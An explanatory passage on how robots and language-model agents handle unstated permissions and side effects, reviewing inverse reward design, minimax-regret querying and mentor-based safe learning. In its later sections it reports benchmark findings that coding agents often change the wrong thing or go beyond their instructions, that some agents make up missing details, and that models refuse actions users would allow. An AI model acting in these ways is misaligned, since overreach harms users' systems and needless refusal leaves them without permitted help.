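3. It uses Bayes' rule to work out which true aims are plausible. The training environment has no lava, so an Alice who hates lava would have been just as likely to write this reward function as one who doesn't mind it. The robot therefore remains uncertain about lava but learns her view of grass.
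4. It draws a sample of plausible reward functions and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them.

The second step resembles the Boltzmann rule:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the average true reward the robot would get in the training environment if it followed the written reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the method entered lava much less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method still helped when the robot had no lava detector and relied on 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked less well when the written reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then had to find a reward function over the raw measurements that would explain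 behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and work out how uncertain to be about that function.

The method can detect that a designer overlooked a feature only if that feature was absent from the training environment. Suppose a designer tests the delivery robot on a map that includes the courtyard, and the written reward leads the robot through it. The method treats this as evidence that the designer approves, even if the designer never looked at the route. It assumes that designers considered everything in the environment, just as most methods assume that couriers did.

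Like offline pessimism, planning for the worst case makes the robot avoid good surprises along with bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would miss. They expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

Instead of planning for the worst case, a learner can use *minimax regret*, choosing the plan whose largest possible shortfall from the best plan is smallest. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) found that this performed much better under the true rewards than planning for the worst case. The learner can also use minimax regret to decide when to stop asking. A robot that stays on the main road can lose at most 3 points a trip compared with the best plan, so it needs no more answers if its owner accepts that loss.

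### Asking which side effects are allowed

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how a robot can choose a few good questions. Someone gives the robot a goal and mentions some things it may change and some it mustn't. The robot treats everything else as off limits until it gets permission. In the paper's example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest way crosses a clean carpet, and other ways involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile.

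The robot first finds out which permissions could matter. It plans as if it could change anything it is unsure about, and finds that the best route dirties the carpet. It then plans as if the carpet were off limits, which leads it to move a box and open a door. It repeats this until its plans involve no new objects. In the example, one door and one box appear in none of these plans, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

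Next, the robot compares the questions it could ask. For each one, it works out how much worse it could do than if it had asked a better question, assuming the worst case about which changes are really allowed. It then asks the question for which this gap, called regret, is smallest.

Suppose the delivery robot can ask about only one of two routes, the courtyard, worth 8 if allowed, or a riverside lane, worth 7 if allowed. If it asks about the courtyard, the worst case is that the courtyard is closed and the lane is open. The robot then stays on the main road, worth 5, when it could have had 7, so its regret is 2. If it asks about the lane, the worst case is that only the courtyard is open, and its regret is 3, so it should ask about the courtyard.

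Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the method in 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets. Where they could check every possible question, their method found one as good as the best, in less time than checking them all. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest when there were many relevant carpets and the robot could ask about only a few.

Minimax regret doesn't account for how likely each answer is, so a robot with trustworthy probabilities should choose its questions by average gain instead. Suppose the courtyard has a 99% chance of being closed and the lane has a 10% chance. Before any deduction for asking, a question about the courtyard gains an average of 0.03 points per trip, while one about the lane gains 1.8.

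Zhang, Durfee and Singh's later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), does use probabilities, for cases where the robot has no safe plan to fall back on. The robot asks about one thing at a time until it finds a safe plan or establishes that none exists. It aims to ask as few questions as possible on average.

Suppose roadworks close the main road, and every other route enters the courtyard by the archway and leaves by the east gate or the west gate. The archway has a 50% chance of being allowed, and each gate has a 60% chance. A robot might start with a gate because a yes is more likely there, and would need 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the archway, it needs only 1.7, because a no there rules out every remaining route. These figures match an example that Zhang, Durfee and Singh work through. If the robot learns that no route is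 safe, it tells the person that it can't complete the task safely.

Both methods treat a feature that nobody mentioned as unknown, so they don't mistake silence for a deliberate prohibition. But both need a list of every feature that might matter, in terms the person understands. If a robot's map didn't record that ambulances use the courtyard, the robot could ask a sensible question about driving there but wouldn't ask about blocking an ambulance.

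### Learners that ask for help

A robot can hand over the decision whenever it meets an unfamiliar situation, instead of asking about particular side effects. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when this is enough to prevent *catastrophes*, which they define as any irreparable harm. In each round, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner's score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, so small risks build up. With a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, the learner has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds without one.

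They assume *local generalization*, which means that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The extra risk of following the advice for situation x′ in situation x is at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′.

Even so, they prove that a learner can't always both stay safe and gradually stop asking. The proof divides situations into many small regions, so that the learner can't use advice about one to learn about the others. If there are far more regions than questions, the learner has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds little risk, but the learner makes so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain, even when the mentor's own actions would never have caused one.

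The learner can do better if the mentor follows a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm keeps a weight on each policy the mentor might be following, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. It usually acts on a policy chosen according to these weights. It asks the mentor at random from time to time, and also when it is about to take an action that the mentor is not known to have taken in a similar situation. As the number of rounds grows, the algorithm's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks both shrink towards zero.

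The learner's questions may become less frequent only very slowly. For T rounds and situations described by n numbers, the bound on questions grows roughly as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million rounds is about 100,000 questions if n is 1, but about 720,000 if n is 10, which is more than a courier would accept from a robot.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the approach to learners that must also earn a high reward when their actions have permanent effects. To show why the learner needs help, they describe a choice between two untried actions, one leading to "Heaven" and the other to "Hell", with no way back. Nothing the learner has seen distinguishes the two, so no method can guarantee a good result without outside information.

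These guarantees measure the learner against its mentor, so a learner can meet them and still miss actions the mentor overlooked. A robot that asks the courier "What would you do here?" will hear "Take the main road" whether the courtyard is forbidden or the courier has never thought of it. If the courier has never thought of it, the robot will match the courier and miss the same shortcut. Plaut and colleagues describe a result by Kosoy (2019) in which the learner can approach the best possible reward even if its mentor doesn't. But this requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, and a courier who never thinks of the courtyard has no chance of cutting through it.

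In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) design a learner that lets its mentors try new things first. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it initially assigns some probability to a very large loss. Once its rewards are consistently high, trying something new could gain it only a little and, by its estimate, might lead to that loss. When its expected reward falls below a fixed level, a mentor takes over. They prove that the learner, acting on its own, will not be the first to cause any event with a sufficiently simple description. "A robot enters the courtyard" is probably simple enough, so a robot with this design would wait for a mentor to enter first, whether the courtyard was forbidden or just overlooked.

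### Do language-model agents ask when they should?

Recent tests suggest that language-model agents, which send emails, edit files and run programs for their users, ask too rarely. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier studies with similar findings. In one, ten models asked for too little clarification, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them.

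Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 2,208 versions of routine maintenance instructions, such as to delete an old branch of a project when several branches fit the description. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent. Telling them that a mistake would affect a shared system and be hard to undo barely made them less likely to act. They should have asked at a much lower level of doubt when the possible loss was larger.

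In *DelegationBench* (2026), Pochampally separates two reasons to ask. An agent may lack a fact, such as which of two files the user means, or it may know every fact and still lack permission. Ten models saw 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action, and chose whether to act, ask permission, request information or refuse. They then had to carry out 48 of the tasks with simulated tools.

Every model asked less often when it had to act than when it judged somebody else's proposal. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Phrasing the same question differently also changed how often a model chose to act, by up to 52.5 percentage points. A company that tests its robot by asking "Would you check before crossing?" could therefore get a misleading answer.

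The models responded to some of the right features. They chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, although some of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways. Three of the models received explicit written rules and followed them almost perfectly. Most of the failures came from cases where nobody had said what the agent was allowed to do, which is also the courier's situation.

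Agents that ask questions often ask about the wrong thing. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), simulated users left some of their requirements unsaid, mostly in tasks that involved finding information. GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) were the only models that asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of runs on those tasks. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

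### Three different questions

The robot could ask the courier "Did you consider the courtyard?", "Why don't you use it?" or "May I use it?", but only the answer to the last question can settle what the robot should do.

In the earlier example of the camera in the van, p was also 46%. Learning that the courier had considered the courtyard raised it to 100%, and learning that they had overlooked it lowered it only to 30%. Both figures are above 15%, so the robot would stay on the main road after either answer. For a single trip, it would gain 0.6 points by asking permission straight away, but lose about 0.2 points by first asking whether the courier had considered the courtyard and then asking permission if they hadn't.

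"Did you consider it?" is more useful for learning about *other* shortcuts. Suppose, as before, that the robot initially treats every value of q, the chance that the courier considers an open shortcut, as equally likely. A yes raises its average estimate of q from 50% to 67%, and a no lowers it to 33%. Now suppose another unused shortcut had a 10% chance of being forbidden before the robot saw any trips. The robot should raise that chance to 25% after a yes, but only to 14% after a no. If it couldn't ask about this other shortcut, it should avoid it after a yes and use it after a no.

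Asking "why not?" can teach the robot more, because a reason can cover many cases. "Ambulances turn there" suggests that the robot should also keep out of other hospital entrances. "The gate takes five minutes" applies only where there is a slow gate, and perhaps not to a robot that can open it by radio. "The van is too tall" may not apply to the robot at all. But the question assumes the courier had a reason. A courier who has never thought about the courtyard may make up a plausible one, and the robot would then learn a rule that nobody holds. It is safer to ask "why not?" only after the courier says they considered the option.

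Asking "May I?" works only if the person asked has the authority and knowledge to answer. The courier can decide whether saving time is worth a rougher ride, but only the hospital can decide who drives through its courtyard. The courier should be able to answer "I don't know", or the robot may mistake a guess for permission.

Even a sincere yes can be unclear. When Pochampally answered the agents' questions with a plain "yes", the answer resolved 97.5% of simple requests for permission, but it was much less reliable when a question also asked about something else, such as "May I use the courtyard, and is the east gate or the west gate better?" The robot also needs to know how far a yes extends, because permission to cross this morning with a parcel for the hospital doesn't cover cutting through every day.

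### What a question does to the answer

Asking about the courtyard makes the courier think about it, which helps a courier who had overlooked an allowed shortcut judge it and start using it. But after asking, the robot can no longer tell from the courier's trips what would have come to mind unprompted, so it should keep the records from before and after the question separate.

The wording of a question may also push the courier towards an answer. "There's a shortcut through the courtyard that would save us time. Shall I take it?" reminds the courier of the benefit but not of the ambulances. "You don't drive through the hospital, do you?" encourages the courier to say no. A courier who is asked "Did you consider the courtyard?" may say yes to avoid looking careless, which would make the robot more confident of a ban that doesn't exist.

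A better request describes the action, its likely benefits and drawbacks, and what the robot will do without permission. For example: "I could drive through the hospital courtyard instead of the main road. It would save about three minutes, but I don't know whether vehicles are allowed there or whether I'd be in anyone's way. May I use it, should I keep to the main road, or do you not know?" This request still isn't neutral, because the robot chooses which effects to mention and can't mention a danger it doesn't know about.

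Haste can distort answers in both directions. People under time pressure sometimes call an action wrong when it is only unusual, as in the birthday cake story. People who face a stream of requests may do the opposite and approve them without much thought. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but if people would approve harmful ones at the same rate, the agent can't learn from an approval whether an action is harmful.

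Each question can make the courier's next answer less reliable. If the courier wrongly approves 2% of forbidden routes when a robot asks once a week, but 20% when a robot asks fifty times a day, the robot that asks more often may be more dangerous. Asking only when the answer matters saves the courier's time and helps keep the answers reliable.

### Choosing among thousands of unseen actions

Every demonstration leaves out far more actions than anyone could answer questions about. The robot can start by ignoring any action it would never have a reason to take, as in the method for side effects. For example, driving in circles around a fountain is no use to a delivery robot, so it needn't ask whether that is allowed.

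The learner can then estimate what each remaining answer is worth. For an action that it would otherwise avoid, the expected gain from a true answer is the number of uses times the benefit per use times the chance that the action is allowed. With forty trips and a p of 46%, asking about the courtyard gains about 65 points before subtracting the penalty for asking. Asking about an alley that would save half a point on one trip, and is 80% likely to be allowed, gains only 0.4 points, which is less than the penalty. Asking about driving along the pavement outside a school isn't worthwhile either. That might save 3 points on every trip, but if the chance that it is allowed is one in a thousand, the answer is worth only 0.12 points.

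A common alternative is to ask the question with the highest expected *information gain*, the one expected to reduce the learner's uncertainty most. Ghosal and colleagues choose between kinds of feedback this way. Used alone, this rule favours questions about routes with a 50% chance of being forbidden, even if the robot would never drive down them. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) therefore has an agent ask only if it also expects the answer to help it complete the task. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which studied 700 incomplete software requests, adds that the user must be able to answer. It warns that unnecessary questions waste the user's effort and can fill the agent's working information with irrelevant detail.

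One question can cover many actions that are allowed or forbidden for the same reason. If the hospital has twelve courtyards and one policy for all of them, the robot should ask about the policy. But a question can be too broad. A courier who agrees that the robot may "use shortcuts" is probably thinking of back streets rather than ambulance bays, and an option the courier didn't think of on forty trips may not occur to them when they answer either.

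Asking many questions also increases the risk of mistaken permissions. If the robot asks about 1,000 forbidden actions and gets a wrong yes for only 1%, it ends up with permission for ten of them. It will then use whichever of those ten save the most time. The robot should check with somebody else before relying on a permission that is both surprising and useful.

### When no answer comes

The courier may be asleep or driving and not reply, and the robot still has a parcel to deliver. When p is 46%, crossing without an answer loses 6.2 points on average, so the robot should take the main road. It shouldn't treat silence as agreement or objection, since the courier may not have read the message.

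In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) analyse a learner with no mentor. On each round, it can abstain, which always scores zero, or act, which can gain at most 1 point but can lose any amount. If there is no limit to how unfamiliar a situation can be, a learner that always acts on the first round can have an infinite expected loss. Their method acts only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and only where it has no evidence of harm. They also prove that if every situation is far from anything familiar, no method can be sure of learning when to act without heavy losses, and they conclude that the learner should then always abstain.

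The result depends on having a safe way to abstain. The delivery robot can abstain by taking the main road. Stopping under the archway would also avoid doing anything new, but it could block an ambulance. If roadworks close the main road and nobody replies, the robot may have to keep the parcel and report that it couldn't deliver it.

Whether people treat an unmentioned action as forbidden can depend on the kind of rules they have learned. Gerald Gaus and Shaun Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, taught people rules and then asked about actions the rules didn't cover. People who had learned prohibitions tended to conclude that anything else was permitted, while those who had learned permissions tended to conclude that anything else was forbidden. So a courier who gives the robot a list of streets to avoid may expect it to use its judgement elsewhere, while one who lists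 approved streets may expect it to keep to them.

Pochampally's scenarios support the same conclusion. In twelve of them, the user hadn't asked for the proposed action, such as moving a meeting when asked only to check the calendar for conflicts. The ten models almost always declined to go ahead, but in eight of the twelve cases at least two of the three people who labelled the scenarios would have let the agent act. The labellers were computer science students judging small, everyday tasks, so this is weak evidence about ambulances. But it suggests that a robot that treats every unmentioned action as forbidden will sometimes be stricter than its users want.

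The courier's forty recorded trips are closer to a list of permissions than a list of prohibitions, because each trip shows something acceptable, but the courier never said the list was complete. The harm a mistake could do is therefore a better guide to the robot's default than a general rule that unlisted actions are allowed or that they are forbidden. If the robot could easily undo a mistake, such as by turning back from a private car park, it might try the new route and report what it did. If a mistake could delay an ambulance, it should keep to the main road and record the courtyard as unknown rather than forbidden, so that it asks again when somebody can answer.
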